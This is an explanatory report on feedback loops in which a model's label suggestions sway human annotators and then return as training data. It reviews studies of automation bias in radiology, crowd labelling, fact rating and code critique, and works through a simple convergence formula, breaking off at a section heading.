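# Feedback loops in which a model's label suggestions return as its own training data

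## What the loop is and where it occurs

Most machine-learning systems learn from labelled examples, and people supply many of the labels. For example, an ophthalmologist might draw a box around a lesion in a photograph of a retina, or a contractor might record which of two chatbot answers is better. Labelling is slow, so the software often displays a model's guess first, which the annotator accepts or changes. If developers then train that model or its successor on the finished labels, the new model learns partly from the old model's output, which creates a feedback loop.

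Suppose a user has asked a chatbot why their bread comes out dense. Answer A says in two sentences that the dough probably needed longer to rise. Answer B lists nine causes. The annotator comparing them sees a model's verdict that B is better because it is more complete. She would have picked A on her own, but after seeing the verdict she rereads B, finds nothing wrong with it, and clicks "confirm". The database records "B preferred to A", just as it would for an annotator who really did like B. Once the database holds several thousand records, the developer trains the next version of the model on them. The new version favours long answers slightly more, and it produces the verdicts for the next batch.

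The loop may not push the model further toward its earlier suggestions. Annotators may reject most of them, and the model may have been right in the first place. The outcome depends on how often annotators defer to the model, whether it is right when they do, and how the resulting labels affect it in training.

### Suggest, label, retrain, test

The loop starts with a suggestion from the *assisting model*, the model whose output the annotator sees. The suggestion can be a verdict, a score, a critique, a text draft or a box on an image.

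An *unaided label* is the one an annotator gives without seeing any model output, and an *assisted label* is the one she gives after seeing the model's suggestion. For scores, the *adoption weight*, *a*, is the fraction of the distance from her unaided label to the suggestion that she moves. If she would have given an answer 6 out of 10, the model suggests 8 and she settles on 7, *a* is 0.5. It is 0 if she ignores the model and 1 if she copies it. "A or B" verdicts have no halfway point, so a more useful number for them is the *false acceptance rate*, *q*, which is the share of wrong suggestions that annotators accept. An annotator who accepts three out of ten wrong suggestions has a *q* of 0.3.

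The developer then trains a model on these labels. This *trained model* may be the assisting model itself, its successor or a different model. Training does not reproduce the labels perfectly, and the *learning error*, *e*, is the systematic gap between the labels and the trained model's judgments. If annotators give a certain kind of answer 7 on average and the trained model gives it 7.5, *e* is half a point. If another round of labelling and retraining does not change the model's judgments, they have reached a *fixed point*, which may or may not be close to the judgments people would have made unaided.

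Finally, the developer tests the trained model against *reference labels*, the answers that the test treats as correct. They are often called gold labels or ground truth, but these names overstate their reliability, since reference labels also come from people, sometimes with a model's help. A case that two models get wrong in the same way is a *shared error*. If one of the models helped write the reference label and its error remains there, the test marks the other model's identical error as correct.

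With chatbots, the label is usually a *preference label*, a record that one answer is better than another. Developers use these labels in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the simplest form of this process. Annotators rank possible answers, and the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority. The developer uses the combined rankings to train a *reward model*, which can score any answer, and then uses its scores to train the chatbot. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the preference labels. Developers can also use a *judge model*, a language model that scores or compares other models' answers. Either a reward model or a judge model can serve as the assisting model, so the annotator's click on the bread question may reach the chatbot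 through one or two intermediate steps.

Retraining closes the loop. In a *closed loop*, a model trains on labels that it influenced. In a *single pass*, the assisted labels are used only for testing, so any distortion in them can make a score inaccurate but cannot enter the next model and grow. The same annotation software can be used in both cases. Yuan, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *CALICO* that common tools such as Label Studio and Prodigy can pre-fill labels for experts to accept or edit; whoever exports the labels decides how to use them. Their own system, CALICO, falls between the two cases. Experts inspect a language model's labels and comment on the errors, and once they approve the change, the system uses their comments to revise the model's written instructions. The revised instructions change the model's next suggestions, although its weights stay fixed.

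### Loops in use

In the simplest form of the loop, a person reviews every suggestion. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at the National Medical Center in Seoul. A detector first learned from 81 retinal photographs that experts had labelled by hand. In each later round, the software picks 50 unlabelled photographs, the detector draws boxes around what it classes as lesions, ophthalmologists edit the boxes, and the detector trains again on everything labelled so far. Eight rounds bring the labelled set to 481 photographs. The hospital uses the annotation software in clinical practice, and labels from routine reading continue to feed updates of the model.

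The drafts seem to change the labels. Kim and colleagues compared 36 photographs that one ophthalmologist labelled from the detector's draft and another labelled from scratch. The drafts saved no significant time, but the doctors confirmed significantly more lesions with them. Most of the additional lesions were microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels that are easy to overlook. The detector trains on all the confirmed boxes. The extra ones may well mark real lesions that an unaided doctor would have missed, but some may be false alarms that a doctor let stand, and a count of confirmed boxes cannot separate the two. Kim and colleagues raise this risk and leave the rate of false confirmations to future work.

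Their main experiment compared four ways of choosing the next 50 photographs. They write that all four necessarily arrive at the same final model once the pool runs out. This requires an unstated assumption that a photograph gets the same label no matter which version of the detector drafted it. That assumption amounts to setting the adoption weight to zero, and the comparison of 36 photographs gives some reason to doubt it.

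Garg, Burns and colleagues at Google already used this design in 2024, in *ImageInWords*, to build a set of 9,018 long image descriptions. An image-to-text model drafted each description, and crowd workers corrected and extended it. After every 1,000 samples, the team retrained the model on all the corrected text so far. Within the first 3,000 samples, the drafts grew from about 15 words to more than 150. Early in such a project, the annotators mostly influence the model, because a 15-word draft leaves them to write nearly everything. Longer drafts give the model more opportunity to influence the annotators. As a precaution, the team showed annotators in the later rounds both the model's draft and the previous person's version, without telling them which was which.

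Having people review every suggestion is expensive, so a second arrangement sends them only some. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from chatbot answers, each of which had to be rated accurate or inaccurate. It accepted an AI rater's verdict wherever the rater's confidence exceeded 0.62 and used human ratings for the other 280 sentences. The combination was right 89.3% of the time, against 87.7% for the AI rater alone. The experiment was a single pass, for which this division of labour is sensible. But if somebody trained the next AI rater on the pooled labels, about 85% of those labels would be the old rater's own unchanged verdicts. The published accuracies imply that the old rater made roughly 125 mistakes among the sentences it was confident about and 110 among the rest, so more than half of its errors would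 enter the training data without human review.

A third arrangement involves no person, and developers of language models use it alongside the others. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually detailed account of how Skywork AI assembled 26 million preference pairs for a series of reward models. Fewer than 20 annotators took part. Before an annotator read a pair, language models had written a guideline for judging it and, for many pairs with a checkable answer, had also ruled the responses correct or incorrect. Annotators could consult chatbots too, although the protocol prohibited relying on them fully. Liu and colleagues count the resulting labels as human annotation, but in this report's terms they are assisted labels.

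They served as test data for the reward model and as worked examples for a group of judge models, which labelled the pairs that the reward model was trained on. Eight rounds of this yielded about a million pairs. The remaining millions came from a second stage that involved no people. In that stage, one filter kept any pair whose existing label matched the prediction of the best reward model so far, and sent the other pairs to the judge models. A reward model therefore helped select the training data for its successors.

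Using related models adds another path for the loop. *Related models* are models that are the same, belong to one family, or were trained on one another's outputs, and they may well make the same mistakes. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B were among the models that wrote the guidelines and labels, and the reward models started from smaller members of the same two families.

*Claude's new constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, describes labelling without people more briefly. Anthropic's model Claude uses the constitution, a document of values and principles, to produce several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses, and all of these data can train future versions of Claude. It is harder to establish how widely developers show suggestions to human annotators. Coyne surveyed landmark papers on RLHF and found that technical reports often explain their annotation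 choices only partly or not at all.

### Why the unaided label is the baseline

When an assisted label matches the suggestion, the annotator may have already agreed with it or may have given way. Distinguishing the two requires a comparison with blind labels, collected from people who have seen no suggestion. The annotation guidelines in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describe such a setup for preferences. Annotators read two research reports side by side, headed "Report 1" and "Report 2" with the model names removed, and must choose one without being shown a verdict.

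Such a label is not the same as the truth. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged pairs of answers, then judged them again three days later with their earlier choices hidden. Over 75 comparisons, they preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. Because people change their minds even without a model's suggestion, an experimenter can't attribute every change that follows a suggestion to the suggestion itself. Different people also disagree. Yuan and colleagues had two trained experts label how intimate users' messages to a companion chatbot were, and the experts agreed on only 34.8% of the messages. The team kept two sets of reference labels instead of merging them. For material like this, the baseline is a range of human judgments, and a loop can distort their spread as well as their average.

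Moving away from the baseline is often an improvement. On the factual sentences of Jain and colleagues, unaided raters were right 75.1% of the time and the AI rater 87.7%, so a rater who deferred to the AI on a random sentence would more often gain than lose. But people do not defer at random or only when they should. Among the 280 sentences on which the AI rater was unsure, seeing its evidence, reasoning and verdict raised accuracy from 71.3% unaided to 86% where the verdict was right, and lowered it where the verdict was wrong.

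Liu and colleagues also report a gain from assistance. Their starting reward model averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks. Training it on pairs vetted by annotators who could see only the conversation and the two answers raised the average to 71.4. The full protocol, which gave annotators model-written guidelines, search engines and chatbots, raised it to 74.2. Some of that gain surely comes from looking things up and running code rather than from deferring to a model's opinion. They also found that people without language-model tools matched the company's gold labels on 81% of objective pairs, while judge models guided by human examples matched 93%. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because annotators had used language models to help make the gold labels.

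Questions of preference, unlike questions of fact, may have no answer outside the annotator's head. Jain and colleagues call preferences a slice of data on which humans are "definitionally more accurate" than AI. Coyne's paper separates three roles that an annotator can play. First, she may be extending the designers' own judgment to cases they have no time for, and a suggestion then improves her label if it brings her closer to what they would have said. Second, she may be giving evidence. If the evidence concerns a fact, a suggestion helps when it makes her label more accurate, but if it concerns what her community finds offensive, a suggestion contaminates the sample, much as a pollster would by reading out the expected answer before each question. Third, she may belong to a representative group with some authority to decide how the system should behave, in which case a label copied from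 the model has none of that authority, even if it is reasonable.

Even in this last role, a suggestion can help. Suppose an annotator prefers the tidier of two programs, reads in the model's critique that this program crashes on empty input, confirms that it does, and switches. Her new label is still her own judgment, but better informed. The database entry would be identical if she had switched after seeing only "B is better".

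## How much of a model's suggestion ends up in the label

The rate at which annotators accept a model's suggested labels does not measure how much the suggestions influenced them. Suppose annotators keep 73% of the suggested labels. The suggestions had little effect if annotators would have chosen the same labels 70% of the time without help, but a large effect if they would have done so only 40% of the time.

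### Separating influence from agreement

To measure the influence, the experimenter splits annotators at random, has one group label the items blind as a control, shows the other group the suggestions on the same items, and compares how often each group's labels match the model's. Call the match rate *m₀* for the unaided group and *m₁* for the assisted group. In the simplest model, a fraction *a* of the assisted annotators copy the suggestion and the others answer as they would have anyway:

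*m₁* = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *m₀*, so *a* = (*m₁* − *m₀*) / (1 − *m₀*)

This extends the adoption weight from scores to verdicts, where *a* is the net share of annotators who copy the suggestion. Any annotators who react against the model cancel out some of those who follow it. In the opening example, *a* is 0.1 in the first case and 0.55 in the second.

To measure the false acceptance rate, *q*, the experimenter also has to know which suggestions are wrong, either from reference labels or by planting the errors. A control group is still necessary because unaided people make some of the same mistakes as the model. If 30% of annotators would have made a given mistake unaided and 55% make it after seeing the suggestion, *q* is 0.55, but the suggestion accounts for only 25 percentage points of it. The adoption weight can also differ between right and wrong suggestions, and it should be lower for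 wrong ones if annotators check well.

One shortcut is to ask each annotator for an answer, show the suggestion, and ask again. This estimates *a* for each person, but Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which committing to an answer first made people rely on the AI less, so the procedure may itself lower *a*. Another shortcut, for "A or B" questions, is to tell a random half of the annotators that the model's suggestion is A and the other half that it is B. Under the copying model above, the difference between the shares who then choose A is exactly *a*, so no blind group is needed. But an arbitrary suggestion will often be less plausible than a real model's mistake, so annotators may reject it more readily.

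### GPT-4's themes and the crowd's

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured the uptake of a model's suggestions in a pre-registered experiment with 410 crowd workers and more than 7,000 annotations. The texts were 400 quotes from recorded small-group conversations, 200 from New York about vaccines and the pandemic and 200 from Boston about local concerns before a mayoral election. Annotators tagged each quote with every theme that applied, choosing from 20 themes for New York (for example "Not wanting to get the virus") and 41 for Boston. Five people labelled each quote in each condition, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Even without a model, agreement between annotators in a preliminary exercise was low to medium, depending on the theme.

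The control group saw only the quotes. Three other groups also saw the themes GPT-4 had proposed for the New York quotes. One group saw them as a line of text headed "Suggested tags", another saw the same line with a note that the tags came from AI, and the third saw them already highlighted on the form. All annotators were free to choose other themes.

The majority applied 40% of the themes GPT-4 had proposed when annotators worked without suggestions, and 81–87% when they worked with them, depending on the display. By the formula above, *a* is between about 0.7 and 0.8 for the majority's decision. All five annotators agreed on 8% of GPT-4's themes when unaided and 38% when the themes were highlighted in advance.

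An individual annotator's adoption weight is probably lower, because majority voting magnifies a shift. If each annotator independently applied a suggested theme 45% of the time unaided and 70% of the time after seeing the suggestion, a three-of-five majority would apply it 41% and 84% of the time, respectively. That is close to the published result, but the individual *a* would be only about 0.45. This is a rough illustration because real themes vary in how obvious they are, but a developer who trains on majority labels will get the larger shift.

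The suggestions also changed how common the themes appeared to be. In the unaided labels, "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest personal motive for vaccination, appearing 4 times in 200 quotes. When annotators saw the text suggestions, it appeared 19 times and tied for second most common. A health department using the assisted labels could reach a different conclusion about why people in the city got vaccinated.

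Schroeder and colleagues then graded GPT-4 against both sets of majority labels using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the model finds. Averaged over the 20 themes, GPT-4 scored .47 against the unaided labels and .79 against the labels that people had chosen after seeing its suggestions. GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons, so its score rose only because the reference labels had shifted toward them. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, went from .44 to .79 when graded against labels it had influenced. The gain varied widely by theme. GPT-4's score for "Health Education & Support" rose from .20 to .76, while its score for discussion of life after the pandemic stayed at .81. The crowd and GPT-4 already mostly agreed about that theme, so there were fewer labels for the suggestions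 to change.

Annotators took longer with suggestions than without, so they do not seem to have accepted them in order to finish sooner. On the New York quotes, they averaged 54 seconds per quote unaided, 66 with GPT-4's themes highlighted in advance, and about 78 with its themes as text. Some of the extra time may have gone on an additional question that asked assisted annotators to rate the suggestions. Assisted annotators also reported understanding the task better and feeling more confident in their answers. Their failure rate on simple check questions did not change significantly, so they may have become more confident without understanding the task much better, although such easy questions could hardly have detected an improvement.

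The experiment lets us estimate *a* but not *q*, because nobody established which themes were right. GPT-4's suggestions may have included themes that hurried crowd workers missed. They may also have reflected a different definition of "health education", in which case the assisted labels measure GPT-4's concept but are presented as the crowd's. Schroeder and colleagues raise the second possibility and note that experts, or annotators with ties to the community, might be more likely to keep their own interpretation.

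### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Expertise offers some protection, though less than one might hope. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. The researchers chose a suggested category for each image and presented it as the output of an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

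Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of the mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The inexperienced radiologists were also significantly more likely than the others to follow a suggested category that was too high.

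These figures give only upper limits for *q*, 80% for the novices and 55% for the veterans, because a reader could reject the wrong suggestion and still choose another wrong BI-RADS category. A bigger problem is that the study had no unaided arm, a limitation that the researchers acknowledged, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. Without one, the share of the drop that the suggestions caused is unknown. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions happened to be hard ones, radiologists would have misread some of them anyway. However, the images would have to be very hard to explain a drop of 60 points, and difficulty alone does not explain why the readers' experience mattered so much more when the suggestion was wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems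 in clinical use and that no patient's care depended on the readings.

Sánchez also describes a smaller experiment that included unaided readings. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations both with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. If a missing prompt counts as a wrong suggestion that nothing is there, the rate of agreement with it rose from 29% to 61%, and *a* was about 0.45. The exact numbers deserve little weight because there were only ten readers and the researchers had deliberately filled the set of cases with AI errors. But the result shows that the absence of a prompt can also influence readers, and a log of accepted and rejected boxes would not record this.

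Telling people that AI makes mistakes may not help much. In a randomized trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course worked through six written cases with optional suggestions from a language model. Those whose suggestions contained planted errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those with unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the damage without preventing it. In another experiment, physicians given the same wrong advice did about equally badly whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert. That fits the New York results, where labeling the tags as AI-generated made no notable difference to how helpful annotators found them.

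### Students who corrected the model

Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*. They asked 21 social science students to label German tweets as supporting the government's pandemic measures, rejecting them, mentioning them neutrally or being unrelated to them. Seven students worked without suggestions, and seven saw suggestions from a language model trained on 200 tweets labelled by experts. The other seven saw suggestions from the same model at first, and in the second round from a version that the researchers kept retraining on each student's own labels.

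The students' acceptance rate barely changed between the two rounds, going from 73% to 72% with the fixed model and from 68% to 69% with the retrained one. It should have risen if they had come to trust the model blindly. The students also made many corrections. In the fixed-model group, they changed 99 suggestions of "neutral comment" to "unrelated" and overruled 101 suggestions that a tweet supported the measures. Beck and colleagues concluded that the students could still reflect on the model's suggestions.

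The steady acceptance rate is evidence that trust did not grow, at least over 200 tweets, but for the reason given at the start of this section, it does not show that the suggestions had little influence. The 60 control tweets, which every group labelled and which also had expert labels, provide better evidence of influence. Unaided students matched the experts on 71% of them, and students with the fixed model's suggestions on 91%. The fixed model matched the experts on 97%, so agreement with the experts is a reasonable approximation of agreement with the model. On that basis, *a* is about 0.7, much the same as for the New York crowd's majority labels. For the group with the retrained model it is about 0.4, although with so few students in each group the difference could easily be due to chance.

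So the German students did rely on the suggestions, and mostly benefited. The model was wrong on only 3% of the 60 control tweets, or about two suggestions, which is far too few to estimate *q*. It probably did so well because those tweets came from the 200 it had trained on; its accuracy on expert-labelled tweets held back from training was 68%. It must have been wrong much more often on the new tweets, but these had no expert labels with which to count the mistakes that students accepted.

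The corrections show that people catch many obvious errors. One tweet reported that Naomi Campbell had worn a protective suit on a journey. The word "measures" apparently led the suggestion model to class it as a comment on government policy, a mistake a person can spot in a moment. The themes that GPT-4 proposed for the New York quotes were usually at least arguable, and an annotator who asks whether a quote could be about "trust and rapport" will often find that it could. A radiologist can't check a suggested BI-RADS category without reading the mammogram in full. How often people let a mistake stand probably depends at least as much on how plausible it looks and how hard it is to check as on how trusting they are.

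Beck and colleagues also discarded the labels of one student in the retrained-model group as faulty, because the student had spent less than a second on the average tweet and accepted almost every suggestion. That was sensible for building a dataset, but it removed the one annotator whose adoption weight was close to 1. A developer who doesn't monitor labelling times would keep such labels, and in the acceptance log they would look like strong agreement with the model.

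### Verdicts and evidence

Jain and colleagues can measure the adoption weight separately for right and wrong suggestions, because they had reference labels and an unaided group for the same items. To test assistance, they divided the raters into ten groups of about 72 people, nine of which saw different parts of the AI rater's output. The results below are for the 280 sentences on which the AI had low confidence. It was right on only 60.5% of them.

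One group saw the search results, the selected quotations, the AI's reasoning and its verdict, but not its confidence score. Where the verdict was wrong, unaided raters had made the same mistake on 38.5% of judgments, and the published averages imply that assisted raters made it on about 55%. The adoption weight *a* was about 0.5 for right verdicts and a little under 0.3 for wrong ones. The raters could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but the AI was wrong so often on these hard sentences that the gains and losses nearly cancelled, and overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

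Another group saw only the search results and quotations, without reasoning or a verdict. Their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's hidden verdict was right, and where it was wrong they did no worse than unaided raters (64.0% against 61.5%). The form of the help therefore did change the false acceptance rate. With evidence alone, raters agreed with the AI's mistakes about 36% of the time, roughly as often as unaided raters. Where the AI was right, however, evidence alone helped less than the full output, which had raised accuracy to 86%.

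When raters saw the AI's verdict without its reasoning, their accuracy on the AI's mistakes fell, but not by a statistically significant amount. The drop was significant when the verdict came with a confidence score, even though the scores on these sentences were low and generally reflected the AI's accuracy. Raters who saw the AI argue both sides were neither misled nor helped, and Jain and colleagues suspect that many ignored the long text.

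Neither warnings nor a bonus removed the problem. The display warned raters in several places that the AI's output could mislead them. In a follow-up, the researchers promised a bonus equal to an hour's pay for at least 80% accuracy. This made unaided raters more accurate on the sentences the AI got wrong (67.1% against 61.4%), but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse on those sentences than unaided raters with the same bonus. Practice made more difference, and in a later wave unaided raters had improved from 67.3% to 74.1% on the 280 sentences. Showing raters the evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them the full output with its confidence score lowered it to 70.0%. An adoption weight measured at the start of a labelling project may therefore no longer be accurate after a few months.

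### Critiques

A critique gives the annotator a specific claim to check. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI asked labellers to find faults in summaries of long texts. Assisted labellers saw up to eight distinct critiques from a model and could adopt one with a click. They edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted. For some summaries, the researchers had asked the writer to plant a hard-to-detect flaw. Labellers found it 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% without them.

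The writers of these misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted labellers' critiques valid, against 73% of the unaided labellers' critiques. Saunders and colleagues take this as a sign that assistance did not make people noticeably less careful. But the assisted labellers submitted more critiques of both kinds. From the published averages, valid critiques rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary and invalid ones from about 0.23 to 0.39. A later model trained on these critiques would therefore get more examples of real faults and more of false ones. The results do not include *q*, which would require counting the invalid critiques that labellers saw and rejected.

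Critiques also push ratings only downward. Labellers rated model-written summaries 5.6 out of 7 on average without critiques and 4.9 with them. The lower rating may be fairer, since people had been missing real faults. It may also be partly because a list of complaints makes anything look worse, and the experiment had no matching list of strengths to test this.

OpenAI later tried the idea on computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to point out errors in ChatGPT's answers, and gave its comments to contractors as a pre-filled draft of their own review. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and took around 50 minutes per example. They often deleted comments or kept them unchanged, but less commonly added new ones. The resulting reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial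 complaints than CriticGPT's own, but more than the reviews contractors wrote alone. So even experienced people with plenty of time removed only some of the model's false claims.

McAleese and colleagues also revisited ChatGPT training data that a first annotator had rated "flawless". Where CriticGPT claimed to find a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases the critique led to a substantially lower rating. When second annotators re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the critiques, because the 24% figure covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and those were probably worse than average. The researchers warn that critic models may remove some human biases and introduce new ones, and that consistent new biases in the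 labels could harm the model that trains on them.

### Comparing two answers

None of these experiments covers the annotator with the bread question, who sees a model's verdict on a pair of answers and has to choose one. Saunders and colleagues started with a comparison task but abandoned it because it was harder to work with. Preferences are difficult partly because measuring *q* requires a wrong suggestion, and on a matter of taste no suggestion may be wrong. The adoption weight avoids this problem because measuring it requires only a blind group or randomly assigned verdicts.

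Indirect evidence comes from research on choice blindness, in which experimenters secretly switch a person's choice and see whether they notice. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators who had compared AI answers did not notice that their recorded preferences had been swapped. An annotator who misses a reversal of her own choice may well also accept a model's label that contradicts it. But a swapped label is presented as her own decision, and a label from a model gives her an obvious reason to look again. It would therefore be risky to use a number from the swap experiments to estimate how often annotators accept a model's verdict on which answer is better. Using numbers from the factual tasks above would also be risky, because an annotator who doubts the model on those tasks can at least look something up.

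## What retraining does when annotators rely on the model only in part

Most of the adoption weights estimated above lie between about 0.3 and 0.8, so an assisted label usually combines the model's suggestion with the annotator's own judgment. In the simplest version of the loop, repeated retraining doesn't remove the human influence, because annotators add fresh judgment to every new batch of labels. But a small error in training can grow to several times its original size.

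### The simplest loop

The arithmetic here is an illustration with invented numbers, not a description of a real project. Consider the share of answer pairs in which the longer answer wins. Let *h* be the share that annotators would give unaided, and *fₜ* the share that the model gives in round *t*. Annotators who see the model's output produce a mixture of the two:

label = (1 − *a*) × *h* + *a* × *fₜ*

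The developer trains the next model on these labels, and training adds the learning error *e*:

*fₜ₊₁* = (1 − *a*) × *h* + *a* × *fₜ* + *e*

Now let *gₜ* = *fₜ* − *h* be the gap between the model and the unaided annotators. Subtracting *h* from both sides gives

*gₜ₊₁* = *a* × *gₜ* + *e*

Each round therefore multiplies the existing gap by *a* and then adds *e*. The gap stops changing when the amount that fades equals the amount that training adds, which happens at

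*g* = *e* / (1 − *a*)

This is the fixed point. Each round multiplies the model's distance from it by *a*, so if 0 ≤ *a* < 1, the loop converges to it from any starting model.

Suppose unaided annotators would choose the longer answer in 50% of pairs, and training adds 3 percentage points. A first model that learns from unaided labels then prefers the longer answer in 53% of pairs. If *a* is 0.5, annotators who see its output choose the longer answer 51.5% of the time, and the next model 54.5%. Later models reach 55.25% and 55.6% and level off at 56%, which is 6 points above the annotators' own figure. Other adoption weights give these results:

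| Adoption weight *a* | Final gap of the model (points) | Final gap of the labels (points) | Models trained until the gap reaches 90% of its final size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 27 | 22 |
| 1 | no limit | no limit | never |

The gap grows slowly with *a* at first and then very fast. When *a* is 0.95, the formula gives a gap of 60 points, which would mean the model prefers the longer answer in 110% of pairs, so the formula's linear assumption must fail before *a* gets that high.

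An error in the starting model matters less than a learning error, because it enters the loop only once. If the first model favours longer answers by 20 points and *a* is 0.5, the gap falls to 13, then 9.5, then 7.75, and approaches 6. At *a* = 0.9, the gap grows from 20 points to 21, then 21.9, and approaches 30. The original 20 points still shrink by a tenth each round, but the new errors build up faster. Errors that vary at random from round to round do less harm, since they partly cancel. At *a* = 0.9, independent random errors of typically 3 points leave a gap of typically about 7.

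At *a* = 1, the annotators' own judgments have no influence on the model. If training is exact, each new model copies the old one, and any judgment the first model started with can persist indefinitely. With a learning error of 3 points, the gap grows by 3 points a round until it reaches the end of the scale. Research on *iterated learning*, in which each learner studies the previous one's output, has similar results. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) recounts that a chain of learners who follow Bayes' rule converges on their *prior*, the assumptions they held before seeing any data. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) applies this result to language models that train on their own output, treating the model's built-in biases as the prior. Full adoption can therefore preserve the first model's judgments or replace them with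 the biases of the training process, depending on how exact the training is.

Experiments on numerical advice suggest that typical weights are well below 1. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), investors who had chosen a pension portfolio saw an AI recommendation and could revise their choice. On average, they moved 41% of the way toward the recommendation, including the 77 people who changed nothing. In the forecasting experiment of *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), the estimated weight was 0.55 for one AI source and 0.65 for another. At weights from 0.41 to 0.65, a learning error of 3 points becomes a gap of 5 to 9 points. At the *a* of 0.7 to 0.8 for the New York crowd's majority labels, the same error would become a gap of 10 to 15 points. Nobody retrained a model in these experiments, so the gaps are only predictions from the formula.

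### When adoption varies from item to item

Individual responses can vary widely around an average weight. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, asked 157 British family doctors to estimate the cancer risk of 20 hypothetical patients, then showed them a risk calculator's estimate and let them revise their own. The mean weight on the calculator was 0.54, but the doctors ignored it in 29.0% of responses, adopted it fully in 27.2%, and moved about halfway to it in only 12%.

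Other tasks produce more compromise. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) found that a simple averaging rule best described how 89 people used a machine's advice when judging the mix of blue and orange in a display. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* (Helmer, Ventura and colleagues) pooled 49 experiments and also found that compromise was the most common response and full adoption fairly rare, although studies and participants differed widely.

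The effect on the loop depends on whether the full adoptions fall on the same items. If different doctors defer on different patients, the average label for each patient is still a mixture, and the average *a* for that patient determines the result. If all the doctors defer on the same few patients, *a* is 1 for those patients and their labels contain no human judgment. The percentages from Pálfi and colleagues pool all the patients, so they fit either possibility.

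Reliance on the model also varies between annotators. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that annotators with a more favourable view of AI left more wrong labels uncorrected in pre-filled tables of emissions data. The difference matters more when one trusting annotator labels a whole category than when several people label each item.

So the condition for keeping human judgment in the loop applies to each item separately. On items where *a* is below 1, the model's starting judgment fades, and raising annotators' unaided judgment by 10 points would raise the end point by 10 points. The model can keep its starting judgment on items where *a* equals 1. The average of *a* over items is a poor guide to either outcome. If *a* is 0.1 for half the items and 0.9 for the other half, a learning error of 3 points produces gaps of about 3 and 30 points, or 17 on average, whereas the average weight of 0.5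 would predict 6.

Some workflows set *a* to 1 by design for part of the data, as Jain and colleagues did when they accepted the AI rater's confident verdicts without human review. A developer could leave such items out of training, but *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining can lose its guarantee of convergence when labels are available only for the cases that a model accepted.

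Majority voting can also push *a* to 1, even when individual annotators rely on the model only a little. Suppose 40% of unaided annotators would choose answer B, and a quarter of all annotators copy the model's suggestion. If the model suggests B, 55% choose it (the quarter who copy, plus 40% of the rest). The majority label is then B, and the next model learns to suggest B again. If the model suggests A, only 30% choose B, so the label is A. The first model's suggestion therefore persists through retraining, although the individual adoption weight is only 0.25. In this example, any weight above one-sixth is enough. On a clearer question, where only 20% of unaided annotators would choose B, the weight must exceed 0.375.

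The *a* in the condition must therefore describe the label used for training, after any voting. Training on the vote shares instead doesn't solve the problem if the next annotators see only which answer the model favours, since they still see a 55% share as "B". Even without any learning error, the model also ends up 15 points from the unaided share. A simulated recommender system in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) behaved similarly. Its decisions raised or lowered the probability of a positive outcome by 20%, and although the model started unbiased, its error after repeated retraining settled at about 0.2 in one group and −0.2 in the other.

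The analysis so far assumes that the model learns each item separately. Real models generalize, so correcting the boxes on one kind of retinal photograph will change the boxes a detector draws on similar photographs. Both human judgment and errors can spread to unchecked items this way.

### Performative prediction

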